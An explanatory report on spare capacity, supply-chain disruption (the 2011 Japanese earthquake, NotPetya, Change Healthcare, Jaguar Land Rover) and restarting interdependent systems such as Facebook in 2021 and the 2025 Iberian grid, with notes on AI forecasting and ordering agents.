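Training shortens the time people need, and slack lengthens the time they have. Suppose one server needs 10 milliseconds of work for an average request, and both the arrivals and the amount of work vary at random. If S is the average work time and ρ is the utilisation, the share of time the server is busy, the average time from a request's arrival to its answer is

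T = S/(1 − ρ)

| Utilisation | Average time per request | Average after demand rises by 5% | Time to clear the backlog from a one-minute stop | Time until full if load grows by 1% of capacity a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 33 ms | 38 ms | 2.3 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 90% | 100 ms | 182 ms | 9 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 95% | 200 ms | 4,000 ms | 19 minutes | 5 minutes |

At 70 per cent utilisation, users would hardly notice a 5 per cent rise in demand. At 95 per cent, the same rise makes the average request take 20 times as long, though the extra demand would have to last an hour or more for the queue to grow that much. If engineers need 15 minutes to respond to steadily growing load, they can prevent an overload only in the 70 per cent case.

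Large services can run closer to their limits than small ones without slowing down. If 100 such servers share one queue at 95 per cent utilisation, the average wait is only about 1 millisecond, because some server is usually about to become free. But if six fail, the other 94 cannot keep up. Fast responses are therefore poor evidence that a large service has enough spare capacity.

### Whether AI removes slack

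Spare capacity costs money every day and is only occasionally useful, so a company that can predict its needs more precisely has a reason to keep less. David Woods, who studies how organisations cope with disruption, calls a broader version of this the law of stretched systems. In a 2025 interview summarised in Counter Errorism's *Episode 15*, he argued that leaders rarely use a new technology to reduce workload or create a buffer, and instead exploit the new capability. *Take it to the Limit* (Bashir, Deng and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from Google, where predicting each machine's peak use raised usable processor capacity by 10 to 16 per cent. In simulations, the predictions also caused fewer errors than a policy based on each task's own allocation, so the extra usable capacity doesn't show that the machines became less safe.

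Better prediction can also improve reliability while reducing spare capacity. *Autopilot* (Rzadca, Findeisen and colleagues, 2020) describes a Google system that uses machine learning to set how much memory each program may use. A program that exceeds its limit may be shut down, so people tend to ask for too much. With Autopilot's machine-learning method, an average of 23 per cent of the reserved memory went unused, compared with 46 to 60 per cent when people set the limits, and severe memory failures were about a tenth as common.

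Both could improve because Autopilot changed the limits a few hundred times as often as people did, so the reserve was more often where programs needed it. The comparison may be biased, since the programs that were hardest to predict may have stayed under manual control. Rzadca and colleagues therefore also followed 500 programs that switched to Autopilot. Unused memory fell from 75 to 20 per cent, and the combined total of days on which each program ran out of memory fell from 348 in the month before the switch to 48 in the month after. This comparison may also be biased, because it included only programs that had switched successfully.

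These results are good evidence against the claim that AI always trades safety for efficiency, but they cover everyday memory shortages at one company, not the sudden loss of a whole region. Autopilot learns from past use. In its simpler method, a measurement generally loses half its weight every 48 hours, so a surge from 30 days ago has about 1/33,000 of the weight of current use. Program owners can reserve extra capacity for failover, but they have to ask for it. Google also buys fewer new machines because of the savings, which fits Woods's prediction.

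A smaller reserve can cover forecasting errors just as reliably if forecasts improve, but it runs out sooner when something else goes wrong. Suppose a grid operator keeps a reserve of three times the typical error (the standard deviation) in its demand forecast. If AI reduces that error from 500 to 300 megawatts, the reserve can fall from 1,500 to 900 megawatts with the same chance of covering a forecasting error. But if something outside the forecast removes 30 megawatts of generation a minute, the smaller reserve lasts 30 minutes instead of 50. Similarly, a shop that predicts its sales well can hold less stock, but it will run out sooner if deliveries stop.

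Recent outages provide little evidence on whether AI is reducing reserves. Investigators of the Iberian blackout described weak voltage control. In its final report on its email outage of 12 November 2026, Microsoft attributed the missing servers to planned maintenance. Neither blamed AI for reducing reserves, but an outage report is unlikely to mention spare capacity that a company removed years earlier.

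Automation can also give people more time to act. Rzadca and colleagues describe a program with manual limits whose memory use kept growing because of a bug. Its monitoring system began paging engineers at about 17:30, but they didn't raise the limit until 19:30. They would probably have had more time to find the bug if Autopilot had been raising the limit automatically. However, Bainbridge warned that automatic control can compensate for a fault and so hide it until it is out of control. An operator can gain the extra time and still be warned of faults by setting an alarm for unusually large or frequent adjustments.

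### Which failures need automatic stops

Bainbridge advised relying on manual shutdown only if the process can safely run for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. If it can fail within seconds, it needs a reliable automatic response. If no such response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process. When failure would take longer than seconds but less than several minutes, operators can sometimes gain time with a few actions practised until they are automatic.

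People can usually handle problems that develop slowly, such as a slow memory leak, a growing backlog, a fuel shortage over several days, or a faulty update released in stages with long enough waits between them. They can't be the main defence against a voltage collapse, a runaway trading program or a configuration change that reaches every region within seconds. Knight Capital could have compared the orders leaving its program with those entering it, and stopped trading automatically when the two no longer matched. It already had automatic shutdowns for some trading strategies run by another group at the firm.

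On a power grid, the automatic stop is load shedding, so a false alarm blacks out customers needlessly. A badly chosen stop can also spread the failure. In 2003, many important lines disconnected because their protective relays reacted to overloads as if they were short circuits. This sped up the cascade and carried it beyond Ohio.

### How to measure the loss of slack

To find out whether AI is removing slack, an operator could measure how long the system can survive a standard shock, such as the loss of its largest component at peak demand, with nobody intervening. It could then time its staff in unannounced drills. If the staff take longer to respond than the system can survive, they can no longer stop that kind of failure, even if everyday faults have become rarer.

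The operator should make both measurements before and after introducing the AI. It should also record whether it kept the freed capacity, filled it with new work or stopped paying for it. A company with many separate clusters could introduce the AI in a random order and compare the clusters that have it with those still waiting, which would avoid the bias in the Autopilot study. Severe outages are too rare for such a trial to compare how often they occur, so the comparison would have to rely on the shock tests.

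## Tracing disruption through firms and supply chains

When a company stops working, its customers and suppliers may have to stop too, even if nothing is wrong with their own equipment. Customers run out of the parts it makes, and suppliers lose its orders. If its computers are down, it may be unable to send or pay bills, which leaves other firms short of cash. When a company that provides a shared service, such as payment processing, stops working, thousands of users can be disrupted at once. This is a common-cause failure, but each user can then disrupt its own customers and suppliers.

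### How stock delays a stoppage

Many manufacturers use just-in-time supply, in which parts arrive shortly before the factory needs them. This saves money and storage space, but the factory holds only hours or days of stock, so it has little time to find a replacement when deliveries stop.

Suppose a chip maker supplies a company that makes control units, which supplies a car plant, which supplies dealers. The control-unit company holds 5 days of chips, the plant holds 1 day of control units, and the dealers hold 30 days of cars. If the chip maker stops, the control-unit company stops after 5 days, the plant stops after 6, and the dealers run out of cars after 36.

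| Length of the chip maker's stoppage | Days lost by the control-unit company | Days lost by the car plant | Days lost by the dealers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 days | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 days | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| 40 days | 35 | 34 | 4 |

The number of working days each firm loses is the length of the original stoppage minus the total days of stock between that firm and the chip maker. After the 4-day stoppage, no firm has lost a day of work, but the control-unit company has only one day of chips left. A second stoppage soon afterwards would reach the car plant in two days.

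A car plant may have a thousand direct suppliers, and one missing part can halt the line, so the plant can face frequent interruptions even if each supplier rarely has one.

Suppliers depend on cash in the same way. A supplier that spends £20,000 a day and has £200,000 in the bank can last ten days without income. If it goes bankrupt, a customer that is ready to reopen may no longer be able to get the part.

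### The Japanese earthquake of 2011

How far a stoppage spreads is hard to measure, because firms that trade with each other often share an industry and a region, and may do badly for the same reasons. Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2020), in *Supply Chain Disruptions*, avoided this problem by studying the earthquake, tsunami and nuclear accident that struck north-east Japan in March 2011. The four worst-affected prefectures produced only 4.6 per cent of the country's output.

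The study used a credit agency's records to find out who traded with whom among some 750,000 firms, about 21,000 of them headquartered in the disaster area. It then compared sales growth over the following year at firms with close trading links to the area and firms with only distant ones.

| Firms outside the disaster area | Fall in sales growth, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Customers of disaster-area firms | 3.8 |
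| Customers of those customers | 2.8 |
| Suppliers of disaster-area firms | 3.1 |
| Suppliers of those suppliers | 2.1 |

Missing inputs and lost orders therefore both did harm, and the harm faded only slowly with distance. Carvalho and colleagues estimated from a model of the economy that the disaster took 0.47 percentage points off Japan's growth the next year. Without trading links between the disaster area and the rest of the country, the figure would have been 0.21, so the links accounted for more than half of the loss. The loss was serious for an economy that had been growing by about 0.6 per cent a year, but industrial production returned to its earlier growth rate within a year.

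The records show whether two firms traded but not how much, and annual sales can't show which firm stopped first. Power shortages elsewhere in eastern Japan also complicate the comparison. The growth figures depend on the model's assumptions about how easily firms can replace one input with another.

The damage also depends on which firms stop. The average firm in the data had five suppliers, while each of the 100 best-connected had more than 4,000. The same model estimates a more than 10 per cent chance that, within 30 years, an earthquake in the Tokai region will cut growth by as much as 2.17 percentage points. The loss could be that large because Tokai is a manufacturing hub.

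### NotPetya

NotPetya, the most damaging malware attack on record, began spreading on 27 June 2017 through M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian tax program. *NotPetya* (Steinberg, Stepan and Neary, 2021) reports that about 80 per cent of Ukrainian businesses used it. Hackers from Russian military intelligence broke into the company that made M.E.Doc, hid backdoors in the program's updates, and used them to install the malware on customers' computers.

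From there NotPetya spread by itself in two ways. EternalBlue, a tool stolen from the US National Security Agency, let it enter other Windows machines through a flaw for which many companies had not installed Microsoft's patch. A second tool, Mimikatz, took passwords from an infected computer's memory. NotPetya could use those passwords to enter patched machines too, so a company that had patched nearly every computer could still lose them all. The ransom demand was a disguise, since the attackers had kept no way to restore the files.

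The Danish shipping company Maersk had M.E.Doc installed on a computer in Odessa. Maersk's worldwide network had few internal barriers, so NotPetya reached offices and ports on other continents within minutes. Staff took about two hours to disconnect the network. By then the company had lost its booking system, and 17 of its 76 port terminals could not load or unload ships.

The ships sailed normally, but Maersk's chief executive said that the affected terminals could not move cargo for up to two days. *Cyberattack cost Maersk as much as $300 million* (Los Angeles Times, 2017) reports a longer closure at the company's Los Angeles terminal, from 27 June to 1 July. Lorry drivers queued at ports without knowing when they could collect their loads, and staff took orders by WhatsApp and kept records on paper.

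Maersk had backups of most servers but not of its roughly 150 domain controllers, which determine who may use which system. Each controller held a copy of the others' data. That protected Maersk against losing a few, but NotPetya wiped them all at once, except one in Ghana that a power cut had disconnected. The Ghana office's internet connection was too slow to send the data, so employees flew it to Britain. Maersk rebuilt 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in ten days, but full recovery took nearly two months. The company estimated its own loss at up to $300 million.

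### How much NotPetya cost other firms

Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (*Pirates without Borders*, 2020) measured how NotPetya affected firms it never infected. They identified eight large listed companies that the attack damaged directly, including Maersk, FedEx and the drug maker Merck, and traced 233 of their customers and 320 of their suppliers. They compared each customer and supplier with firms of similar size in the same industry and country, before and after the attack.

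The customers' yearly profits fell by an amount equal to 1.3 per cent of their assets, about a quarter of a typical firm's profit. The total drop was $7.3 billion, four times the $1.8 billion that the eight companies reported losing. Crosignani and colleagues found no significant effect on suppliers, or on the customers' own customers.

The fourfold figure is very uncertain. The standard error of the $7.3 billion estimate of customers' losses implies a 95 per cent range from under $1 billion to about $14 billion. The comparison would also overstate the loss to the whole economy if unaffected rivals took over some of the customers' sales, but the $7.3 billion leaves out customers of the private companies, hospitals and government agencies that NotPetya damaged. The evidence that customers suffered is fairly strong, but it doesn't support using four as a standard multiplier.

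The customers absorbed the loss without cutting jobs or investment. They spent their reserves and borrowed more on their bank credit lines, at slightly higher interest rates. The attack happened during an economic expansion, when credit was easy to get. In a financial crisis, the damage from the same attack might well have spread further.

### Change Healthcare and Jaguar Land Rover

Malware in one firm can stop an industry without spreading to other firms. In February 2024, criminals used stolen login details to break into Change Healthcare through a remote-access system that lacked multi-factor authentication. Change Healthcare, a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth, passes bills and payments between insurers and a large share of the country's hospitals, doctors and pharmacies. The company disconnected its systems to contain the attack.

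Hospitals' own computers still worked, but many hospitals could not check patients' insurance or send bills. When the American Hospital Association surveyed nearly 1,000 hospitals that March, 94 per cent reported financial harm and 74 per cent reported effects on patient care, such as delays in authorising treatment. The association had an interest in publicising its members' losses, but the more than $6.5 billion that UnitedHealth had advanced by late April to keep care providers operating also indicates the scale of those losses.

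At the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR), the main problem was lost orders. After a cyberattack in late August 2025, JLR shut down its computer systems and stopped production for about five weeks. The Cyber Monitoring Centre (2025), a British body that classifies cyber incidents, estimated the cost to the UK at £1.9 billion across more than 5,000 organisations. Each week without production cost JLR's British factories about £108 million. The total also includes a slow recovery, repairs to JLR's systems, and losses among dealers and several thousand suppliers.

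The estimate comes from an October 2025 model, which assumed that production would return to normal by early January and that JLR would keep its key suppliers solvent. Official statistics also show a large effect. The ONS, Britain's statistics office, reports that vehicle manufacturing fell by 28.6 per cent in September 2025, which took 0.17 percentage points off that month's GDP, though restructuring at a commercial vehicle plant contributed to the fall.

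Claims Journal (2025) reports that small suppliers told a parliamentary committee they had at most a week of cash left. Jaguar Land Rover's *Statement on Cyber Incident* (2025), issued on 25 September, said the company had restored more of its invoicing capacity and was clearing a backlog of payments to suppliers. The government then guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to the company to support its supply chain.

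In a survey of 84 local firms, 35 per cent had cut staff hours and 14 per cent were making redundancies, according to the Black Country Chamber of Commerce's *Black Country businesses count the cost of JLR cyber-attack*. Eighteen per cent of respondents were outside JLR's supply chain but still felt the effects. Firms in trouble were probably more likely to answer, so these percentages may be too high for the region as a whole.

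JLR's suppliers suffered badly, while Crosignani and colleagues found no clear harm to suppliers after NotPetya. This is probably because their data cover large firms with many customers, whereas a small company that makes seats for one model of Range Rover can't sell them to anyone else.

A loose group of criminals first claimed the JLR attack, but The Star's *A US$2.5bil whodunit* (2026) reports that investigators now suspect Russian involvement. Experts point to the new type of ransomware and the strategic timing (Muncaster, *Russian Hackers Accused of Destructive Attack on Jaguar Land Rover*, 2026). If they are right, the attackers may have chosen JLR partly for its place in the supply chain. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that leading AI models can now break into simulated company networks unaided, though its tests included no active defenders. Stoppages like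 JLR's will therefore probably become more frequent than past records suggest, even if each one spreads no further than before.

### Automated ordering and swings in demand

Retailers and manufacturers have used software to forecast demand and reorder stock for decades, and many now use machine learning for the forecasts. Language-model agents have begun to take over other parts of purchasing and transport. Walmart uses software from Pactum to negotiate with some suppliers, and the American freight broker C.H. Robinson uses AI agents to quote prices and process orders.

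The companies that sell such tools are also shared service providers. In November 2024 a ransomware attack on Blue Yonder, a supply-chain software company, disrupted warehouses at the British supermarket chain Morrisons and staff scheduling at Starbucks.

Automated ordering could also make supply less stable through the bullwhip effect, in which small changes in what customers buy become large swings in orders further up the chain. Suppose a shop, a wholesaler and a factory each keep two weeks of stock, based on the latest week's orders, and deliveries are immediate. Customer purchases then rise from 100 units a week to 110. The last two columns show what happens if all three firms base their stock on the shop's sales instead.

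| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 1, shared sales figures | Week 2, shared sales figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers buy | 110 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| Shop orders | 130 | 110 | 130 | 110 |
| Wholesaler orders | 190 | 70 | 150 | 110 |
| Factory makes | 370 | 0 | 170 | 110 |

A 10 per cent rise in sales makes the factory nearly quadruple its output and then stop production. Sharing sales figures removes most of this fluctuation.

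Researchers study the effect with the beer game, which *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026) describes as a simulated chain of a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Human players usually make the swings worse because they forget about ordered goods that haven't arrived yet and order more. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (2026) reports that language-model agents make the same mistake, and cites a study in which their orders varied widely between runs of the same game.

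In *MANGO Arena* (2026), agents based on three different models all amplified swings in demand, and the swings grew larger further up the supply chain. One retailer agent ordered 18 units three times in a row, then 12, then nothing for two rounds, then 24 twice, although the game offered no savings for ordering in large batches. Customers still received at least 94 per cent of what they wanted in every game, so the harm fell mostly on the rest of the chain. Simple scripted rules gave the whole chain a better score than the agents did in five of six comparisons. A rule that only passed on each order as it arrived caused almost no amplification, except at the supplier during a simulated fire.

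Automation can damp the swings in orders or amplify them, depending on the ordering rule. Current language models seem to set order quantities poorly, although one study found that the swings shrank when agents negotiated with each other. All of this evidence comes from games, and real buyers usually have contracts, order limits and staff who would question an odd order. A company could let a tested formula set the quantities and use an agent to look for exceptions, such as a storm warning. Capping how much an order may change in a week would also help, but it would leave shelves empty when demand really jumped.

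### Costs and benefits of the remedies

Extra stock is the simplest remedy. Suppose a plant uses £10 million of parts a day, storing and financing stock costs 20 per cent of its value a year, and each lost day costs £20 million. Holding one more day's stock of every part then costs £2 million a year, which is worth paying if a shortage outlasts the existing stock more than once in ten years. Stocking only cheap parts that are hard to replace costs far less. After the 2011 earthquake, Toyota had suppliers hold two to six months of chips, and it kept producing in early 2021 while other carmakers cut output. The stock only delayed the disruption by some months, and Toyota had to make deep cuts that September. Extra parts would not have helped JLR, because its own factories had stopped.

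The best evidence for second suppliers comes from NotPetya. Customers of damaged firms had no measurable fall in profits if they had at least five suppliers in the damaged firm's industry. For those with one to four, profits fell by 2.9 per cent of assets. Firms with many suppliers may differ in other ways, so the number of suppliers may not explain the whole gap. Still, the affected customers seem to have decided that they needed more suppliers. Within six months they had formed 13 to 15 per cent more new relationships with alternative suppliers than similar firms had. A second supplier means smaller discounts and more testing, and it gives little protection if both suppliers buy from the same third company.

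Firms can switch suppliers more easily when they use standard parts. Crosignani and colleagues found that disruption was worse when the damaged supplier made specialised products, using high research spending as a sign of specialisation. Designing a product around standard parts can reduce its performance, however, and a flaw in a common part affects every firm that uses it.

Network separation could have kept NotPetya inside Maersk's Ukrainian operation. Maersk's technical staff had planned and budgeted for the separation, but it did not count towards executives' bonuses and nobody carried it out. The advertising company WPP lost only about $15 million to NotPetya, partly because its systems were not fully integrated, though unlike Maersk it also had no ports to run. Separation makes data harder to share and adds systems to maintain. It also does not help a hospital whose payment processor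 has failed. The hospital needs a contract with a second processor and enough cash or credit to last until it has switched.

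## Restarting systems that depend on one another

A firm's stock or cash has to last until the failed service restarts, and a restart can take far longer than the collapse. In April 2025, the power grid in Spain and Portugal collapsed within 32 seconds of the first large disconnection. According to The Portugal News (2026), restoration took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, which the official investigators called rapid.

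Many parts can fail at the same moment, but they have to restart in order, because most of them need something else to be working first. Suppose a data centre has lost power and has to start these seven systems:

| System | What it needs in order to start |
|---|---|
| Power | Nothing, because the site has its own generators |
| Network | Power |
| Address directory | Network |
| Control plane | Address directory, login system |
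| Database | Control plane |
| Login system | Database |
| Customer services | Database, login system |

In one example, engineers restart seven systems one at a time. The first three start, but the restart then stalls because the control plane is waiting for the login system, which is waiting for the database, which is waiting for the control plane. Engineers don't notice this circular dependency in normal operation because they can restart any one of the three while the other two are running. An emergency password stored on site would let the control plane start without the login system, and the remaining systems could then follow. If each system takes 20 minutes to start, restarting all seven would still take 2 hours and 20 minutes.

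Engineers may also have lost the network they use to reach the equipment, as happened at Rogers in 2022. Backlogs and returning users can then overload each part as it starts, as they did to Microsoft's email servers in the outage that began on 12 November 2026.

### The Facebook outage of October 2021

Facebook's apps send each request to a small facility near the user, which passes it to a large data centre over the company's own fibre network, the backbone. On 4 October 2021, during routine maintenance, a command meant to assess the backbone's capacity took down every connection in it. Facebook (2021) explains that a bug kept an audit program from stopping the command.

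The small facilities also housed Facebook's DNS servers. Facebook had programmed these servers to withdraw their BGP route announcements if they could not reach the data centres, since that normally means one site has a bad connection. With the backbone down, no site could reach the data centres, so they all withdrew their routes. The DNS servers were still running, but the rest of the internet could no longer reach them.

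When Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp became unreachable worldwide, lookups of facebook.com at Cloudflare failed from about 15:50 to 21:20 UTC, according to Martinho and Strickx in *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet*. Apps and users kept trying to connect, so DNS services around the world handled 30 times as many queries as usual.

Facebook's engineers could not reach the data centres remotely because their normal route and the separate "out-of-band" network for emergencies were both down. Many of their diagnostic tools had also stopped working because they relied on Facebook's DNS. The company had to send people to the data centres, where strict security made it slow to get in and hard to change the equipment.

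Snopes' *What Caused the October 2021 Facebook Outage?* (2021) says that digital badges stopped working and locked employees out of their offices. Communications of the ACM's *What Caused the Facebook Outage?* relays news reports that engineers could not enter the data centres either. Facebook's account doesn't mention badges and attributes the delay at the data centres to security procedures. The evidence that doors depended on the failed network is therefore stronger for the offices than for the data centres.

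Once Facebook's engineers had restored the backbone, they brought services back gradually. Power use at individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts, and a sudden increase could have damaged electrical systems or overwhelmed caches. Facebook credits its earlier drills for the smooth restart, although none had simulated the loss of the whole backbone.

But the monitoring tools at Facebook (now Meta) worked poorly for several more hours, when engineers most needed them. @Scale's *Building Resilient Monitoring at Meta* (2023) reports that tens of thousands of engineers and thousands of reconnecting systems all sent queries at once, and some monitoring systems received four to ten times their usual daily peak.

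Facebook considers better everyday security worth the slower recovery. That is reasonable, since attempted break-ins are common and outages like this one are rare. But a company can keep strict security and still practise emergency entry, so that staff don't have to work out the procedure during an outage.

### How a black start works

A black start is the restart of a power grid without supply from any neighbouring grid. It is difficult because most large power stations need electricity for their own pumps, fans and controls before they can generate any. Operators usually proceed in five steps:

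1. They start a plant that can run without outside power, often a hydroelectric one. It needs only a battery or a small diesel generator to open its water gates and start its controls.
2. They connect it to a nearby power station and a few customers, which creates a small working grid called an island. They add lines in short sections because an almost empty line pushes the voltage up.
3. They add generation and customers in matching blocks.
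4. They join neighbouring islands once each is stable.
5. They reconnect the remaining customers as more power stations start.

The blocks have to be small at first. When demand suddenly exceeds supply by ΔP, the frequency starts to fall at a rate of

ΔP × f / (2 × H × S)

where f is the normal frequency, S is the capacity of the running generators and H is how many seconds their stored rotational energy could supply full output. Take f as 50 hertz and H as 3 seconds. If operators connect 20 megawatts of customers to an island with 200 megawatts of generators, the frequency falls by 0.83 hertz a second. Unless the generators respond, it reaches 49 hertz in 1.2 seconds, low enough to trigger automatic load shedding in much of Europe. On a grid with 25,000 megawatts of generators, the same block would lower the frequency by less than 0.01 hertz a second.

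Reconnected customers also use more power at first than they did before the outage. After several hours without electricity, the refrigerators and electric heaters in a district all switch on together, so a district that normally draws 20 megawatts may briefly draw 40.

To join two islands, operators have to match their voltages and frequencies, then close the switch between them when their alternating currents are in step. If the frequencies differ by 0.1 hertz, the islands come into step once every ten seconds. If the switch may close only within 10 degrees of perfect alignment, each opportunity lasts about half a second. Closing it at the wrong moment can damage generators or black out both islands again.

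### The Iberian restoration

Spain began its restart with supply from France and Morocco and added black starts later, whereas Portugal began with two black-start plants and later received supply from Spain (Gouverneur, 2025, *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025*). The table is based mainly on the Spanish government's *Informe no confidencial Comité de análisis 28A*. The time for Portugal comes from Power Peak Digest, and the 04:00 entry from the grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025).

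| Spanish time, 28–29 April | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:33 | The blackout is complete |
| 12:44 | Power from France reaches the Basque Country |
| 13:04 | Power from Morocco reaches southern Spain |
| 13:07 | The first 31 megawatts of Spanish demand return |
| 14:46 | All nuclear plants have outside power for their own equipment |
| 15:14 | The first thermal generating unit connects |
| 17:49 to 19:53 | Operators join the main islands |
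| 18:36 | Spain begins to supply Portugal |
| 00:22 | Portugal's transmission grid is fully restored |
| 04:00 | Every substation on Spain's transmission grid has power |
| 07:00 | 99.95 per cent of Spanish demand is back |
| 14:36 | Spain ends the state of emergency |

The figures of 12 and 16 hours are for the transmission grids. Some Spanish customers waited longer. Only about half of Spanish demand had returned by late evening, ten or eleven hours after the collapse, and full restoration took 26 hours.

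Several restart attempts failed. The Spanish government found that several power plants legally required to start by themselves could not do so stably, and joined only when power arrived from another island. This slowed the rebuilding of the basic grid. The supply from Morocco cut out unexpectedly, and operators had to restart the southern island at 14:34. Some lines tripped repeatedly, according to Power Peak Digest. A faulty circuit breaker delayed one of the lines to Portugal by five hours.

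Communications also failed. Several local network companies could not remotely operate some of their substations, even after these had power again, and had to send crews by road. Control centres had trouble talking to the crews and, in at least one case, the national control centre had trouble reaching a local one. The government's account doesn't say how many of these delays were due to exhausted backup batteries. Particle News' *ENTSO-E Final Report on Iberian Blackout Issues 22 Fixes*, a brief news summary, says the European experts want communications that can last at least 24 hours. A radio mast with a four-hour battery would have stopped working at 16:33, more than an hour before operators joined the first of the main islands.

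Red Eléctrica (2025) calls Spain's connections to other countries crucial to the recovery. The company wants more of them built, but the record of the recovery supports its claim, because French power arrived within 11 minutes and several of Spain's black-start plants, which are meant to start without outside power, failed. The 16-hour recovery is therefore a poor estimate for a blackout that also covers neighbouring countries, since Spain would then have to rely on its own black-start plants.

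### A restart plan that an assessor can check

An assessor should first ask for the restart list and test it for loops. To do this, the assessor crosses off every system that can start without any other, then repeatedly crosses off every system that needs only those already crossed off. If systems remain and none can be crossed off, there is at least one loop among them. The list should cover repair tools, door locks and telephones as well as the service itself. For each loop, the operator should show a way to break it, such as the emergency password in the data-centre example.

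Large software systems change too often for a written list of dependencies to stay accurate. Meta's *Lights Out, Systems On* (2026) describes automatic tests that look for circular dependencies whenever engineers prepare a change to the control plane. The company also built a recovery kit that can start the control plane's own services if the tests miss a loop. The kit can go out of date, so neither measure is enough alone.

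Repair staff need a way to communicate and log in that shares nothing with the system they are repairing. An assessor can test this by having the operator block the main network, then asking an engineer to log in to a router, open a data-centre door and telephone a colleague. Emergency passwords can be stolen, so the operator should lock them away, require two people to release them and raise an alarm whenever someone uses one.

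Instructions, contact details and the keys to encrypted disks should be kept on paper or on a laptop that works offline. During the CrowdStrike failure, some companies could not reach their disk keys. *When the Cloud Breaks* (Murphy, 2025) reports a similar problem in Amazon's October 2025 outage, when customers' written procedures for manual failover relied on Amazon interfaces that were unavailable. Each offline copy needs a date and an owner who replaces it when it goes out of date.

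The plan should also specify who regains access first and how quickly. Meta's monitoring now prioritizes queries from people and from the most essential systems. Rejecting less important automated queries, such as those from load tests, can cut the total number of queries by more than half.

A complete copy of the repair tools on another company's cloud is harder to justify. Meta considered this for its monitoring after 2021 but decided against it. Moving everything would have cost too much, and a smaller copy would have required engineers to guess which data they would need and then use an unfamiliar tool during a crisis. A simple outside telephone or chat service avoids these problems, and any operator can afford one.

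### What drills have shown

By 2016, Facebook was deliberately shutting down data-centre regions in drills run by a team of about two dozen technical leaders (SiliconANGLE, 2016). Since the 2021 outage, Meta has also removed each monitoring system from a whole region about once a month, on a day that software chooses, and users rarely notice. In 2022, when gas shortages threatened the electricity supply of a European data centre, Meta ran some of its largest monitoring systems without that site for several days.

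Those exercises move the work elsewhere before or just after a region goes offline. Meta's newer drills cut the power to an entire region without preparation. A region is typically 50 to 60 times the size of the units Meta had tested before, and millions of services have to start together and find one another. The company first cut power to regions not yet in use, then to its smallest working regions, and finally to large ones.

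The work revealed a fault that smaller tests had missed. When a region loses power, the control plane sends signals telling services to shut down. These signals also shut down parts of the control plane itself, which left other services running with nothing to stop them. Meta changed the control plane so it can ignore power-related shutdown signals.

These results come only from Meta, which gives no restart times. The drills so far have mostly covered storage and databases, not regions serving live users. They also leave the rest of the company running, so the shut-down region has working neighbours, as Spain did in 2025. The 2021 outage, by contrast, disconnected every region at once.

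Grid operators can test individual plants, though they can't black out a whole country to practice restarting it. T&D World reports that the investigators of the Iberian blackout want black-start tests, preferably every three years. Digital Substation adds that plants should repeat them after significant changes to voltage regulators or protection systems. The tests should include keeping an island stable as customers connect, because several Spanish plants failed to provide a stable supply when it was needed.

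### AI tools hosted on the failed cloud

An AI operations agent normally runs in a cloud or AI company's data centre. To help with a repair, it needs that data centre, a login system, an internet connection and up-to-date measurements from the broken service. If any of these depends on the service under repair, the team can lose the agent in the same outage.

Ordinary repair tools have already failed during an outage. In October 2025, according to Murphy, some Amazon customers could not open the management consoles they needed, or saw out-of-date information on them. Murphy works for Akamai, which sells protection against such outages, but Amazon also acknowledged problems signing in to its console. Neither Murphy nor Amazon mentions a repair team that lost an AI tool, so the concern about AI is based on what happened to other software.

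Still, the inference is strong. Many companies would probably call on the same agents during a large cloud outage, and the agents' provider could face a surge like the one that hit Facebook's monitoring. A second AI provider is a useful backup only if it does not share a cloud, login service or network with the first.

Losing the agents would also do more harm as staff came to rely on them. In the earlier example, an agent cut the average diagnosis time from 60 minutes to about 26. If engineers who had lost practice then needed 90 minutes without it, outages that disabled the agent would take longer to repair than before the company adopted it, even though small outages would be repaired faster.

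An operator can keep a smaller model on its own hardware, along with offline copies of its manuals and dependency map. That costs money, and the smaller model may give worse advice. The cheaper precaution is to run some repair drills with the AI tools switched off and record how much longer the team takes.

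## Judging whether a cascade could threaten civilisation

Spain restarted its grid in 2025 with power from France and Morocco. A cascade that left no neighbouring grid working would be far worse, and some researchers think growing dependence on technology is making such a cascade more likely.

An assessor first has to separate three scales. In a regional disaster, the rest of the world still works and can send help. For a global catastrophe, *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025) suggests a rough marker of at least 10 per cent of humanity dying, now more than 800 million people. In a collapse without recovery, people permanently lose the ability to run anything like a modern civilisation. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates duration from recoverability, because a collapse could last for centuries and still end in recovery.

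The Iberian blackout was a mild regional disaster. In *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026) estimate that Spain had 167 more deaths than expected (range 28 to 300) by the end of the second day after the blackout. They found no clear increase in Portugal.

### What the cascade would have to do

To become a global catastrophe, a cascade would have to reach most of the world, stop power, communications and food distribution at the same time, and outlast people's supplies. *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) puts the world's stored food at only a few months' supply. Much of that is grain stored far from the cities that would need it.

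The three systems would almost never fail together by chance. If each stopped worldwide for one random week each century, all three would stop in the same week about once in 2.7 billion years. But if one in ten worldwide power failures also stopped the other two systems, all three would stop together about once in a thousand years. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how closely the systems are linked and what they share.

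### The fragile world hypothesis

In *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020), Manheim proposes that if technology keeps developing indefinitely, the world will become so fragile that a shock big enough to cause complete collapse is almost certain. He argues that the danger comes from accumulating useful technologies that depend on one another, even if no single invention is dangerous.

The argument starts from a formula. If a system needs all of its N parts, and part i fails independently with probability Fᵢ, the probability that the system fails is

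1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂)…(1 − F_N)

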